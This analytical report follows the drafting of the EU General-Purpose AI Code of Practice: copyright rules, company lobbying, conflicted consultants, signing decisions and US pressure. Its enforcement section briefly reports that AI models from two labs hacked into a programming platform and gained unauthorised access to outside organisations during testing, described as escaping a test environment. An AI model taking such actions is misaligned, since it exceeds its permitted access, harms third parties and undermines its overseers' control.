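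In COMMUNIA's *Is web scraping the only copyright concern for AI?* (2025), Paul Keller of Open Future, a COMMUNIA member organisation, criticised the third draft for limiting its rules on opt-outs and piracy mostly to web crawling. He gave the example of Meta, which used BitTorrent, a file-sharing system, to download large collections that included pirated books. The duty to avoid piracy websites would not apply to a company that obtained books this way, because it would not be crawling the web.

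The third draft's measure for data from other sources called for companies to find out whether the crawlers that collected the data had obeyed robots.txt, but that would have done little to show whether a collection of books was pirated. Open Future was closer to rightsholders on this point than COMMUNIA was on output.

### Did companies win "reasonable efforts" in the third draft?

Corporate Europe Observatory concluded that the third draft met many of the technology companies' copyright demands. For example, according to the group, the draft replaced due diligence on datasets with "reasonable efforts to obtain adequate information", and a ban on infringing uses of a model with "reasonable efforts" to reduce the risk of infringing output.

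The example about infringing uses compares the wrong provisions. The European Commission's second draft had two measures on output. Measure 2.9 required companies to make best efforts to prevent overfitting, which happens when a model learns its training examples so closely that it can reproduce them. Measure 2.10 required companies to ban infringing uses in their terms and conditions. The third draft combined both in Measure I.2.5. Point (a), which contains the "reasonable efforts" wording, replaced the rule on overfitting. Point (b) kept the ban in almost the same words but exempted open-source models.

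The dataset example is partly right. The second draft's measure already had "Make reasonable efforts" in its heading and required "reasonable and proportionate efforts" for each specific step. The third draft dropped a separate, unqualified promise to carry out due diligence when buying a dataset, but it changed what a company had to find out much more than the effort required.

Suppose a company buys articles that the seller copied from behind a newspaper's paywall. Under the second draft, the company would have had to ask about copyright and lawful access and consider whether the answers were plausible. Under the third, it would only have had to ask whether the seller's crawlers obeyed robots.txt. If the newspaper's robots.txt had not blocked those crawlers, the answer would have been yes, and the company could have used the articles without learning about the paywall.

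The third draft weakened the copyright rules. It required companies to make reasonable efforts, rather than best efforts, to prevent copied output, and only output that infringes "repeatedly". Companies no longer had to publish a summary of their copyright policy. Slaughter and May's *Copyright and the third draft of the EU GPAI Code* points out that rightsholders could complain about breaches of the Code, but no longer about the unauthorised use of their works in training.

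#### Whether companies caused the changes

The chairs' note on the third draft's copyright section says the section keeps the core of the earlier drafts in a simpler and clearer form. The note does not explain why any duty became weaker, so evidence of the causes has to come from other sources.

The change to dataset checks most closely matches what Google and Microsoft requested. Both companies had objected to the second draft's version, and rightsholders wanted the opposite of what the third draft did. However, in its paper in the German lobby register, Google asked only for the "reasonable efforts" standard that the second draft already contained. Companies as a group probably caused the narrowing, but the influence of Google or Microsoft in particular is only a possibility.

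The new rule on lawful access is harder to attribute to any one group. Companies and COMMUNIA both wanted relief from the old rule, and rightsholders, who were on the opposing side, had also attacked its wording. Because every group had questioned the measure's legality, the chairs had good reason to replace it regardless of what Google and Microsoft said. The replacement, a ban on bypassing technical barriers, was much closer to what COMMUNIA and the companies wanted than to what rightsholders wanted.

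Large providers also complained that "overfitting" was too vague and that a model needs some of it to work well, according to Wolters Kluwer's *Second and Third drafts of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025). The third draft instead referred to memorisation, which is when a model stores training content and can repeat it. COMMUNIA welcomed the new wording because it no longer treated similarity as the problem. Providers and COMMUNIA probably both influenced the change.

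COMMUNIA blamed AI companies for the loss of public information. Its best evidence comes from the AI Office's separate consultation on the template for summarising training data, in which providers opposed naming any of the websites they had scraped, while civil society groups and rightsholders wanted complete lists. The consultation shows what companies thought about disclosure in general, but the Act gave the chairs an independent reason for the change, because it requires companies to have a copyright policy but does not require them to publish it. Companies may therefore have caused this change, but that is not established.

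### What rightsholders said about the third draft

The *Joint statement on the third draft*, issued by the academic publishers' association STM and other rightsholders, said that "No Code would be better than the fundamentally flawed third draft". It objected to the use of "reasonable efforts" throughout the section and to the special status of robots.txt. It also called the complaints process an empty gesture because companies did not have to act on the complaints they received.

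The statement exaggerated when it said that the draft had entirely removed the requirements to be transparent about opt-outs. Companies still had to take "reasonable measures" to let rightsholders obtain this information. Its criticism of the complaints process was accurate, because a company could have met its commitment by setting up an email address, even if it never answered the complaints sent there.

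Euronews (2025) reported a legal objection from News Media Europe, an association of news publishers. The association said copyright law requires companies to avoid using content without permission, so making "best efforts" to avoid it is not enough. Slaughter and May, a law firm without a stake in the outcome, similarly noted that a company could make best efforts as promised but still miss a valid opt-out, and then be unable to rely on the text and data mining exception.

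The Swedish anti-piracy group Rättighetsalliansen criticised the rule on piracy websites in its *Code of practice for general-purpose AI, third draft*. The rule required companies to avoid a site only if a court or public authority had recognised it as a piracy site. The group noted that court cases take a long time. A pirate site can move to a new address much faster than a court can rule on it. But companies need some way to tell which sites to avoid, and an official list is fairer to website owners than the Watch List that the first draft had suggested.

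By contrast, the economic think tank Bruegel argued in *A planned code of practice* (2025) that the third draft was still "unnecessarily restrictive" because it limited the content available for training.

### What became firm in the final text

Slaughter and May reported that the final text had turned several commitments to make "best" or "reasonable" efforts into absolute ones. *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models Copyright Chapter* (Peukert and Castets-Renard, 2025) confirms this, as neither phrase appears in it. Signatories now commit "to exclude" recognised piracy sites and "to identify and comply with" certain opt-outs besides robots.txt.

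The piracy rule also lost an exception. The third draft covered only sites with "no substantial legitimate uses", so it might not have applied to a site that mixed pirated films with some lawful content. The final text covers sites that a court or authority recognises as "persistently and repeatedly" infringing copyright on a commercial scale. Sites without such a finding are still not covered.

The stricter duty on opt-outs covers a protocol only if an international or European standards organisation has adopted it, or if it is state of the art, widely adopted by rightsholders, and generally agreed in EU-level talks that include AI companies. According to COMMUNIA's *Our thoughts on the final version of the GPAI Code of Practice* (2025), the chair argued throughout the drafting that robots.txt was the only international standard available. If the chair was right, the new duty may have applied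 to few protocols, or none, when the Code came out.

The photographer from the earlier example could therefore be better or worse off than under the first draft. Every signatory that crawls the page must obey the opt-out in the picture's metadata if it uses a qualifying protocol. Otherwise, the final text requires nothing, whereas the first draft required best efforts in line with common industry standards. AI companies have some control over whether a protocol qualifies, because they can stay out of the voluntary talks, and a protocol they refuse to accept would be hard to call "generally agreed".

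Three other provisions changed in ways that mattered to rightsholders:

- Companies must publish information about their crawlers and how they deal with opt-outs, and let rightsholders sign up for automatic updates. In the third draft, publication was only an example of how to inform them.
- Companies must act on complaints diligently and within a reasonable time, unless a complaint is clearly unfounded or repeats one they have already answered.
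- Companies must use "appropriate and proportionate" technical safeguards against output that unlawfully reproduces training content, even if it happens only once. Providers of open-source models must warn users against infringing uses.

The final text still only encourages companies to publish a summary of their copyright policy, but it commits them to publishing information about crawlers and opt-outs. COMMUNIA was therefore only partly right when it wrote that the text had abandoned all commitments to public disclosure.

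#### The missing dataset checks

The final text no longer includes a duty to check third-party datasets. COMMUNIA reports that at the last plenary session, the chair said they were thinking of dropping the duty because all categories of stakeholders had criticised it. The only evidence that this criticism led to the change is COMMUNIA's account of the chair's remarks.

Companies objected to having to check datasets supplied by others, while rightsholders objected that the checks were too weak. In a January letter, rightsholders had warned that "flimsy warranties" from a dataset's supplier might wrongly free AI companies from liability. Dropping the duty removed that danger, and the final text adds that copyright law still applies to works that other people scraped. But rightsholders also lost any promise that companies would check a dataset before using it. The result was much closer to what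 companies wanted.

It also widened the gap that Open Future had identified. A signatory that downloads a collection of pirated books may break copyright law but probably does not break any of the Code's specific rules on collecting data.

### Why the late changes favoured rightsholders

The chairs did not publish an explanation for the stricter rules in the final text. COMMUNIA believes that the chairs "finally answered our calls" on opt-outs. Since November 2024, it had asked for the same level of commitment to all suitable machine-readable opt-outs, and it later asked for a full commitment to any standards that emerged. The final wording is close to what it requested. Many rightsholders wanted something broader. In their January letter, they asked the chairs either to leave out robots.txt or to treat it as only one possible tool.

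The wording also fit the chairs' earlier position that the Code could require full compliance only with an international standard. The final text extends that principle to future standards, so the chairs could accept much of COMMUNIA's proposal without admitting that they had been wrong about robots.txt.

Objections from COMMUNIA, publishers and other rightsholders probably caused the stricter rule on opt-outs, as they were the most visible new pressure on the chairs. COMMUNIA's own submissions may have been decisive, but this is less certain. The Act may also have influenced the change, because it requires companies to "identify and comply with" opt-outs without mentioning efforts, and the final text uses the same verbs. But the Act had said this since before the first draft, and the chairs still kept "best efforts" through three versions, so something else must have persuaded them to change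 it.

The new duty to act on complaints probably came from rightsholders, because they had pointed out the exact gap it fills and companies gained nothing from it. The rule on output changed for a different reason. According to COMMUNIA, the chair said they were reconsidering the measure because "memorisation" is a technical term with no legal definition. This is a legal reason for dropping the term, but it does not explain why the new rule is stricter.

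The chairs may also have been balancing the interests of AI developers and the creative industries. Slaughter and May wrote that the Code was late partly because it was hard to make both groups comfortable with the copyright rules. Removing the dataset checks helped developers, and firmer promises on opt-outs and piracy helped rightsholders. However, no published source describes these changes as a bargain.

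### How each side received the chapter

The stricter wording did not win over rightsholders. On 30 July 2025, a broad coalition of them expressed formal "dissatisfaction" with the Code, the Commission's guidelines and the template for training data, calling the result "not a balanced compromise". The statement was published by IFPI, which represents the recording industry (*Joint statement by a broad coalition of rightsholders*, 2025), and by European Visual Artists (2025). Because the coalition was judging all three documents together, its statement is weaker evidence of how it saw the changes to the copyright chapter.

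Culture Action Europe's *Final AI Code of Practice published* was more cautious than hostile. The cultural network called for close monitoring and stressed the warning in the chapter itself that following the Code does not amount to complying with copyright law. Rightsholders can therefore still sue a company that keeps all its promises under the Code, which makes signing less valuable to companies.

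COMMUNIA welcomed the rule on opt-outs and the lighter treatment of open-source models, but called the limited transparency a missed opportunity. Bruegel's *The European Union is still caught in an AI copyright bind* (2025) concluded that the changes would keep AI growing for now but create new problems.

Google signed the code despite its objections on copyright. xAI signed only the safety chapter, so it made none of the copyright promises, though the AI Act still requires it to have a copyright policy.

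## What did companies gain from their access and from the threat not to sign?

The text was already final when Google and xAI announced their decisions about signing. During the drafting, companies met the chairs in workshops that nobody else could attend, and they could refuse to sign a code that the Commission wanted them to accept. A comparison of provisions does not reveal either advantage.

### Access to the chairs

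The fullest account of companies' access is the investigation that Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl published at the end of April 2025. They interviewed participants, some of them anonymously, and read confidential lobbying papers by large technology companies. Most of the people they quoted came from civil society, think tanks and authors' groups, and none spoke for a model provider. The investigation is therefore good evidence of how the process looked from outside the workshops, but weak evidence of what companies said in them.

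The AI Office approved nearly 400 organisations for the process. According to the investigation, 15 of the companies reportedly invited to the provider workshops were from the US, nearly half the total, which implies a list of just over 30. The invited companies included Apple, Amazon, Anthropic, the Japanese investor SoftBank and European developers such as Mistral AI. The other 350 or so organisations could contribute mainly through the surveys and the large online meetings.

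Participants had little chance to argue in those meetings. They had to submit questions beforehand through the polling platform Slido, where others could vote for them. The AI Office normally considered the ten most popular questions, though the investigators' sources said it sometimes avoided controversial ones. Participants could not unmute themselves or post comments, only react with emojis. They could apply for a speaking slot, but the deadline sometimes passed before they had seen the document they wanted to discuss.

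Voting favours questions that many people share, so a children's rights group with a precise objection to one measure might never get its question into the top ten. A company in a workshop with about 30 others had a much better chance of explaining a technical problem and answering the chairs' doubts.

Participants outside the workshops also had trouble organising. Nicole Pfister Fetz of the European Writers' Council asked for a full list of participants but did not get one, so she wrote down the names she saw on screen and looked them up afterwards to find allies. Many civil society groups had only one or two people following the whole process, while large companies had policy teams.

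The investigators' sources said they never received the promised minutes of the provider workshops. If so, other participants could not answer the companies' arguments because they did not know them. Even a summary without names could have prompted a reply.

#### Were developers outnumbered?

At a private meeting with the Commission in January 2025, Google complained that model developers were "heavily outweighed by other stakeholders". This was correct by headcount, since providers made up about 30 of the nearly 400 organisations, or roughly 8%. But participants did not vote on the text, so numbers mattered less than the chance to persuade the chairs. Most other participants also could not easily have obtained a private meeting with the Commission.

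The Commission rejected the investigation's conclusion. Its spokesperson Thomas Regnier said that nobody had received any "structural favouring" and that all participants could engage "through the same channels" (Kroet, *Big Tech watered down AI Code of Practice*). The second claim is hard to reconcile with the Commission's own announcements of provider-only workshops.

The Commission had a better defence, because the AI Act gives providers a stronger role in the drafting than it gives civil society. Jimmy Farrell of the think tank Pour Demain told the investigators that the arrangement could be seen as a compromise, because the AI Office included civil society when it didn't have to and gave providers direct access in return.

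Chatham House's *The EU's new AI code of practice has its critics* (2025) called the process transparent and inclusive. It reports that some people praised the openness but found the speed and the technical knowledge required to be barriers. It also wanted a public report on the difficult questions, including which meetings should be open and how drafters should deal with lobbying by powerful companies.

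Access probably made companies' objections clearer and more persuasive. The chairs' notes to the second draft singled out providers' concerns, perhaps because the workshops had helped companies make their case. But companies may also have had the most specific objections because they would have to carry out the duties. Even after three rounds of workshops, the chairs used the third draft to extend outside testing to every identified risk, despite companies' opposition.

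### The consultancies that handled comments

The AI Office hired a consortium of two consultancies and a think tank to support the drafting. Insiders told Corporate Europe Observatory that the contractors dealt with stakeholders, collected questions for meetings, and reviewed or summarised written comments. All three had ties to model providers:

| Contractor | Ties |
|---|---|
| Wavestone (France) | Helps companies adopt Microsoft's Copilot, won a Microsoft partner award in 2024, and works with Google's and Amazon's cloud businesses |
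| Intellera (Italy) | Belongs to Accenture, which calls itself a key partner of Amazon, Google, Microsoft and others |
| Centre for European Policy Studies (Brussels) | Has Apple, Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft among its corporate members, who pay €15,000 to €30,000 a year |

Summarising comments gave the contractors their best chance to influence the text. The chairs had so little time between the first two drafts that they probably relied on summaries for at least some of the responses. A summary can weaken a request by shortening it or combining it with a milder one. Participants would have found this hard to notice, because they could not read one another's confidential responses.

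There is no evidence that the contractors did this, and not all of their interests favoured a weaker Code. Wavestone also advised companies on complying with the AI Act, and stricter rules would bring it more of that work.

Christoph Demmke, a professor of public management, told the investigators that the Commission has wide discretion in hiring consultants and that such ties are not automatically a conflict of interest. He still thought the ties could compromise the contractors. For him, the important questions were whether the consortium had declared them and whether the Commission had checked them. Wavestone declined to describe its tasks, citing its customers' privacy, and the other two contractors did not respond.

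In June 2025, the two campaign groups complained to the European Ombudsman that the Commission had failed to respond to their concerns, according to Table.Media's *GPAI Code of Conduct* (2025). Kroet, in *Conflicted consultants influencing EU's AI Code*, reported their argument that the Commission should have rejected Wavestone and Intellera because both had a direct commercial interest in the rules. The Ombudsman had already warned, in a 2020 case, against giving policy contracts to companies with a stake in the market concerned.

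The complaint was separate from Sergey Lagodinsky's complaint about energy data, and its outcome is unclear. Even a decision against the Commission would have concerned the award of the contract, not the wording of the Code. To show an effect on the wording, someone would have to compare the contractors' summaries with the original comments.

### A late look at the text

On 30 June 2025, ten days before the final text came out, Nemitz and Oueslati wrote that the Commission had held bilateral meetings with a few leading US companies and given them exclusive access to the latest version.

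If this is true, it gave companies a bigger advantage than the workshops did. A company that reads a nearly finished text can concentrate on the few words that would hurt it most, and nobody else can object to what it proposes. Other participants could not tell which provisions were still open to change.

Paul Nemitz was a senior Commission official until 2025, so he may have had good sources. But the article does not name the companies, give a date for when they saw the text or cite a document. Both writers were arguing for a stricter Code, and Amin Oueslati had campaigned for mandatory outside testing. Regnier's denial does not settle the matter, because he made it two months earlier in response to the investigation.

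Some late changes, such as the allowance for minor gains in capability and the extra time for Model Reports, are what one would expect if companies had seen the text. But the final version also restored six-monthly updates and tightened the rules on copyright opt-outs, so late access did not give companies control of the text. It may have helped them with particular provisions, though its effect on any one provision is not established.

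### Why refusing to sign was a threat

A company cannot refuse to obey the AI Act, but it can refuse to sign the Code and comply in another way. The European Commission's *General FAQ* sets out most of the differences:

| | Signatory | Company that refuses |
|---|---|---|
| Shows compliance by | Keeping to the Code | Reporting its own measures and explaining why they are enough |
| Commission mainly checks | Whether it keeps to the Code | Whether its own measures satisfy the Act |
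| Requests and tests | Normal level | Possibly more information requests and model evaluations |
| Fines | Commission must take its commitments into account | No such commitments to count |

A company gains from signing if these benefits are worth more than the extra cost of the Code's rules. Suppose following the Code would cost a company €10 million a year more than complying in its own way, and simpler supervision is worth €8 million a year to it. The company will refuse to sign. If the chairs drop a rule that accounts for €3 million of the extra cost, the remaining €7 million is less than the benefit, so the company will sign.

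But the chairs do not know these figures. A company that values simpler supervision at €12 million would sign the original text, but it has good reason to hide this and complain as loudly as the first company. The chairs then have to guess which threats are real. If they believe a false threat, they weaken the Code for nothing, and if they dismiss a real one, they lose a signature.

The threat not to sign carried more weight because the Commission cared who signed. It would have to examine each refusing company's measures separately, and a code that most large developers rejected would look like a failure. A civil society representative told Corporate Europe Observatory that the Code would be "a joke" without company signatures, so the organisers wanted to give companies "enough to get them to sign". Nemitz and Oueslati argued that some people in the EU had judged the Code's success by whether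 large technology companies signed it, which allowed companies to use refusal as a threat.

They also thought the Commission had more power than it realised. It could give the Code general validity without any signatures, which would make the Code the official way to assess compliance. If the Commission did not do this and companies still refused to sign, it would have to propose its own rules. They added that refusing could expose companies to negligence claims in the US. This is speculative, because a US court would first have to accept a voluntary European code as evidence of reasonable care.

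Companies' complaints about the Code have been compared with earlier complaints about other rules. Google once claimed that it could not handle requests to remove personal information from search results, and now removes hundreds of thousands of items a year. Carmakers have repeatedly objected to stricter emission limits and then met them. These examples show that a company's protest is poor evidence that it cannot comply. They are less relevant to whether a company will sign the Code, because Google and the carmakers could not lawfully opt out of those rules.

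The threat not to sign remained after the Code was published. According to the FAQ, a signatory can withdraw at any time, and the AI Office will review the Code at least every two years. Companies must then decide whether to sign the updated text, so each revision gives them a new chance to ask for concessions.

### Meta's and Google's statements in February 2025

Industry had already made its arguments when companies began threatening not to sign. In early January 2025, eight digital industry associations told the Commission that the Code would add requirements that were not in the Act.

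On 4 February, Meta's head of global affairs, Joel Kaplan, called the Code "unworkable and infeasible" and said it created unnecessary hurdles for Western open-source models (Stieffatre, 2025, *Meta says future European AI Code of Practice is "infeasible"*). Google's Kent Walker called it a "step in the wrong direction" the same month (Nover, *Silicon Valley and Washington push back against Europe*). Corporate Europe Observatory dates both companies' criticism to about a week before the Paris AI summit of 10 and 11 February.

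Accounts differ on how firm Meta's position was. Nemitz and Oueslati wrote that Meta had announced it would not sign, while the investigators understood Meta to mean that it would not sign without significant changes. The chairs could have won Meta's signature by making concessions only if the second account is right. Google only cast doubt on whether it would sign, which left more room to bargain.

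The third draft came out five weeks after Kaplan's statement, so the chairs had time to react to it. Several changes in the draft moved toward what companies wanted, such as dropping the KPIs and shortening the mandatory list. The lighter duties for open-source models match Meta's complaint most closely. However, other developers of open models also benefited, and the chairs gave a practical reason for no longer requiring providers to monitor retired models.

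Other changes went against the companies, including a broader duty to get outside testing and the rules on models as insider threats. If the drafters had mainly wanted signatures, they would probably have made fewer such demands.

The February statements may therefore have softened the third draft, but the evidence does not support a stronger claim. The chairs had already received most of the companies' arguments through the survey and workshops. The statements added the prospect that companies would refuse to sign, which may have given those arguments more weight. They also coincided with the US government's public attacks on EU technology rules, so their effect is hard to separate from the effect of that pressure.

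### Who signed, and what had they gained?

Most of the large US developers signed the final text, but the list of full signatories has since changed. The European Commission listed 28 in April 2026 and 21 in September. Eight smaller organisations, including Accexible and Lawise, were no longer listed, and one, AI Studio Delta, had joined. None of the best-known developers left.

Companies invited to the provider workshops did not always sign the code. Meta, Apple, SoftBank and Hugging Face were all invited but are not on the September list of signatories. The Chinese developers DeepSeek and Alibaba are not on it either.

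If concessions won signatures, the companies that gained most should have been the most willing to sign. The three companies with the best-documented requests fit this only partly:

| Company | A change it wanted and got | An objection that failed | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google | No KPIs | Mandatory outside testing | Signed |
| Microsoft | Discrimination off the mandatory list | Access for outside evaluators | Signed |
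| Meta | Lighter duties for open-source models | Rules it considers beyond the Act | Refused |

The best evidence that concessions mattered comes from Google. Agence Europe's *Google and xAI announce they will adhere to AI Code of Practice* reported that Google acknowledged improvements when it announced on 30 July 2025 that it would sign. But Google had criticised the text for months and needed to explain why it was now signing, and improvements to the text were a convenient explanation. Its statement doesn't show that it would have refused to sign the second draft.

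Meta announced on 18 July 2025, eight days after the final text came out, that it would not sign (Kroet, 2025, *Meta rebuffs EU's AI Code of Practice*). Kaplan said that Europe was "heading down the wrong path on AI". Meta's threat was therefore real, and any concessions intended to win its signature failed. Its refusal also makes it more likely that the chairs took the other companies' doubts seriously.

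The partial signature came from xAI. The Star's *Musk's xAI to sign chapter on safety and security* reported on 31 July 2025 that the company would sign only the safety and security chapter. The Standard's *Musk's xAI to sign chapter on safety and security* quotes xAI's statement that it "supports AI safety". The amount of work is unlikely to explain the choice, because xAI accepted by far the longest chapter and rejected the two short ones. Those two already included several concessions to companies, but not enough to persuade xAI to sign.

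The copyright chapter is the hardest to explain as a trade of weaker rules for signatures. A representative of a non-profit told Corporate Europe Observatory that the industry's resistance to outside testing was "nothing compared to" its resistance on copyright. Yet the chairs made the rules on opt-outs and piracy stricter in the final text, just before companies had to decide whether to sign, and Google and Microsoft still signed. The two companies may have preferred those rules to the extra scrutiny that refusal could bring. Chatham House similarly concluded that many companies signed rather than risk non-compliance or damage to their reputations.

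### What has refusal cost?

In March 2026, before the Commission could impose fines, an AI Office official said that larger providers had been hesitant to share information, including the training-data summary that the Act requires. Bertuzzi (2026) reported in *EU AI Office would like companies to be more active on compliance* that some smaller providers had been more forthcoming. Most of the large US developers had signed the code by then, so some of the hesitant companies were probably signatories.

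Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to evaluate models, restrict their access to the market and impose fines of up to 3% of global annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). For a company with a turnover of €100 billion, the limit is €3 billion.

The European Commission can fine a company only for breaching the Act, not for refusing to sign the Code. But a non-signatory has to show that its own measures are good enough, and the Commission suggests a gap analysis that compares them with the Code. Meta can therefore avoid promising to follow the Code but may still have to explain, measure by measure, where its practices differ. Bertuzzi (2025) reported in *AI developers see EU code of practice confirmed, initial signatories released* that signatories could also expect smaller fines.

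#### The first information requests

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026. In *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, Mätzler writes that the requests showed the office expected providers to have signed the Code or to be complying with its three chapters in another way. Providers of models with systemic risk received extra questions. Mätzler, whose firm represents model providers in dealings with the AI Office, describes the office's approach before the requests as very cooperative.

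More than 30 companies in the US, Europe and Asia received requests, according to Borak (2026). The September list has 22 companies, including xAI, so at least nine recipients, and possibly many more, were not on it. The Commission did not name the recipients, so it is impossible to tell whether companies that refused to sign received more requests or harder questions.

Tech commissioner Henna Virkkunen said in an interview for Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* that the Commission had not written to every provider because it had already been in close contact with some of them for months. It asked more than 30 companies about copyright, choosing those that had not published their training data summary or had not answered informal questions. On safety, it wanted to know how developers prevent people or AI from stealing a model, how much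 access they give outside evaluators and how they monitor models after release.

Virkkunen's explanation suggests that cooperation mattered more than a signature. Whether a signatory received a request might have depended on whether it talked to the AI Office or ignored its emails. Signing could still help indirectly, since signatories have more regular contact with the office. They belong to a Signatory Taskforce, chaired by the AI Office, that discusses how to apply the Code consistently.

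The Star's *EU questions dozens of companies using new AI powers* (2026) describes the requests as a preliminary step before a possible formal investigation. A company that does not answer can get a second request, and then a fine if it still does not reply.

#### Signatories under scrutiny

The best-known enforcement case so far concerns two signatories, OpenAI and Anthropic. In July 2026, OpenAI acknowledged that its models had hacked into a popular platform for programmers during security testing, and Anthropic said that its models had gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations. In October, Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported that the EU was investigating both companies. The Commission was still questioning them in November, according to Uuk's *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (2026).

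Signing has therefore not protected companies from scrutiny, and in this case it may weaken their position. Euronews noted that it is unclear whether the AI Act covers models that escape from a testing environment. A company that had not signed could argue that the Act's duties do not apply to a model it has not yet released. OpenAI and Anthropic would find this harder to argue, because the Code they signed also applies the test of acceptable risk during development.

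Refusing to sign the Code has not kept Meta out of the European market. *Έτοιμη να αποδεχθεί τις δεσμεύσεις της Meta η Κομισιόν* (Κωστάκη, 2026) reported on 30 November that Meta had told the Commission it would soon launch its AI agent, MUSE, in the EU. Meta may be spending more on lawyers and paperwork than it would have as a signatory, but neither Meta nor the Commission has published figures that would show this. If refusing to sign continues to look cheap, companies will have a stronger threat when the AI Office revises the Code.

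## What part did governments and EU institutions play?

A company that disliked the Code could refuse to sign it. The AI Office and the AI Board had more power, because they could find the Code inadequate and the Commission could then write its own rules. The European Parliament and the US government had no formal role, but they pushed the text in opposite directions. Most of what these public bodies told the chairs is unpublished, so the best evidence of their influence is the order of events and a notice the AI Office placed in the second draft.

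### The United States

US officials criticised EU technology rules throughout the first half of 2025, but their only known objections to particular parts of the Code came late.

| Date in 2025 | US action | Stage of the Code |
|---|---|---|
| January | President Trump calls EU tech rules "a form of taxation" | Survey on the second draft closes |
| 11 February | Vice President JD Vance attacks European regulation in Paris | Chairs are working on the third draft |
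| 11 March | None reported | Third draft appears, with the main softenings |
| April | US Mission to the EU objects to the third draft by letter | Survey has closed and chairs are working on the final text |

At the Paris AI summit, Vance warned that "tightening the screws on U.S. tech companies" would be a "terrible mistake", as Fortune (2025) reported. Associated Press (2025) described the speech as a rebuke to European efforts to curb AI's risks. Neither report mentions Vance asking for a change to the Code, so they provide no specific request to compare with the third draft.

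Vance's speech came four weeks before the third draft and could still have made the Commission or the chairs more cautious, but the chairs had probably settled many of the changes before he spoke. The draft had been due in the week of 17 February, only days after the speech, and they had been working through the survey responses since mid-January. They also greatly extended outside testing in the same draft, which was unlikely to please Washington.

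Brando Benifei, one of Parliament's lead negotiators on the AI Act, told Fortune that the political climate might have contributed to the weaker draft. He thought it naive to expect concessions to satisfy the Trump administration, "because it would never be enough". Benifei was campaigning to reverse the changes and did not mention any contact between US officials and the drafters. Competition commissioner Teresa Ribera had said the EU could not trade away human rights or democracy to placate the US.

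#### The letter from the US Mission

On 25 April, *US government strongly criticizes EU code of practice for AI models* (Bertuzzi and Whitford, 2025) reported that the US mission had written to the Commission and several European governments to oppose adopting the Code in its current form. According to a person quoted in Bloomberg's *US pressures Europe to ditch AI rulebook* (2025), the mission also asked the EU to pause the whole AI Act unless it addressed the US government's concerns.

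In *EU sails past deadline to tame AI models amid vocal US opposition*, Haeck (2025) described the letter as feedback on the third draft. The mission wrote that "several elements in the code are not found in the AI Act", an argument US companies had been making for months. It also asked for improvements "to better enable AI innovation", borrowing the Commission's own new emphasis on innovation.

The letter cannot have led the chairs to soften the third draft, because they dropped the KPIs, took discrimination off the mandatory list and ended the six-month reviews before the mission sent it.

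The mission's letter could have influenced the final text, but its two main requests failed, as the Commission accepted the Code and kept the Act's deadlines. Some late changes, such as the extra time for Model Reports, made the Code easier for companies, but others, such as the return of six-monthly updates, made it harder. The mission repeated arguments that companies had already made, so a match between its letter and the final text would not show whose argument had worked.

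A leading AI scientist thought the drafters should treat the letter as suggestions for improving the Code, according to MLex's *US critique of EU's AI code of practice is helpful*.

The US government might also have influenced the Code indirectly, by encouraging American companies to resist it. Nemitz and Oueslati believed that companies were threatening not to sign to show support for their government. An AI Office official disagreed, saying that the companies were "very proactive" and that their attitude had not changed under the new administration (Kroet, 2025, *US companies still engaging with AI Code despite Trump, says EU official*).

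The official had a reason to play down any trouble, and could see how companies behaved in meetings but not what they discussed in Washington. Still, the official's account fits better with the fact that most of the large US developers signed a Code that their government had asked the EU not to adopt, at least in its earlier form.

### The Commission and the AI Office

The Commission's priorities changed as the chairs were writing the Code. Marcelin and Apraxine point out that the Code was meant to add detail to a law from the Commission's previous term, while the new Commission was trying to simplify EU rules. Former Italian prime minister Mario Draghi had recommended simplification in his 2024 report on competitiveness. In April 2025, the Commission published its AI Continent Action Plan, which included measures to cut red tape.

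The third draft had fewer commitments and no KPIs, which fits this policy. But it came out four weeks before the action plan, and the chairs gave their own reasons for dropping the KPIs. No published document shows the Commission telling them to make the Code lighter. Officials may have encouraged it in private, or the chairs may have noticed the change of mood themselves.

When the final text appeared, tech commissioner Henna Virkkunen said it was "co-designed by AI stakeholders" and "aligned with their needs", according to Andrews in *European Commission receives final version of General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*. The Commission also promised signatories a "reduced administrative burden", but that promise was about supervision and doesn't show that the Commission had removed any duties from the text.

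#### The AI Office's box in the second draft

The chairs acknowledged that the AI Office gave them legal advice. Little of that advice is public. The main exception is an "information box from the AI Office" at the start of the section on systemic risks in the European Commission's second draft. The chairs also signed declarations that stop them from revealing details of the drafting until July 2030 unless the office agrees.

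The office suggested that the criteria for choosing systemic risks, the mandatory list and the list of additional risks "might ultimately be better placed in related AI Office guidelines" than in the Code. It reasoned that systemic risk is a basic concept in the Act and so has to mean the same for every provider, but the Code binds only its signatories. It also gave two reasons for keeping the lists in the Code. Under Article 56 of the Act, codes should cover the type and nature of systemic risks, and under recital 116, the Code should help to establish a taxonomy of them.

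The argument about uniformity is reasonable. If the Code alone determined which risks counted as systemic, a company that signed it might have to assess manipulation, while one that didn't could argue that manipulation was outside the Act. Guidelines would give both companies the Commission's reading of the law.

Moving the lists to the Commission's guidelines would also have meant that the Commission wrote them, instead of independent chairs who had to consider comments from about 1,000 participants. A dispute about discrimination, for example, would then have been with the Commission.

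The box suggests that the office did not control the text, since it could otherwise have had the lists removed without a public notice. The chairs could also have removed the lists themselves if they had agreed with the advice. The two sides seem to have disagreed, or at least not to have made up their minds, and they publicly left the question open.

The office had suggested moving the lists out, but the chairs kept them in the third draft and the final text. The office's reminder that systemic risk has a fixed legal meaning may still have pushed the chairs towards a stricter reading of the definition, which they used in March to justify taking discrimination off the mandatory list. The timing fits, but companies were asking for the same change and the chairs had their own legal reasons, so the office's influence on that decision is possible but not probable.

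#### What the guidelines took over

The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) came out on 18 July, eight days after the Code's final text. They mainly explain which models and companies the duties cover. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of Guidelines for GPAI Models* (2025) lists their subjects as the definition of a general-purpose model, duties over a model's life, criteria for systemic risk, and notification.

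Those criteria help decide whether a model falls under Article 55, but they do not replace the Code's list of dangers, such as cyber offence and loss of control. The law firm Paul, Weiss noted that the Commission had avoided giving an exhaustive list or methodology for determining a model's systemic risk. The risk lists therefore stayed in the Code.

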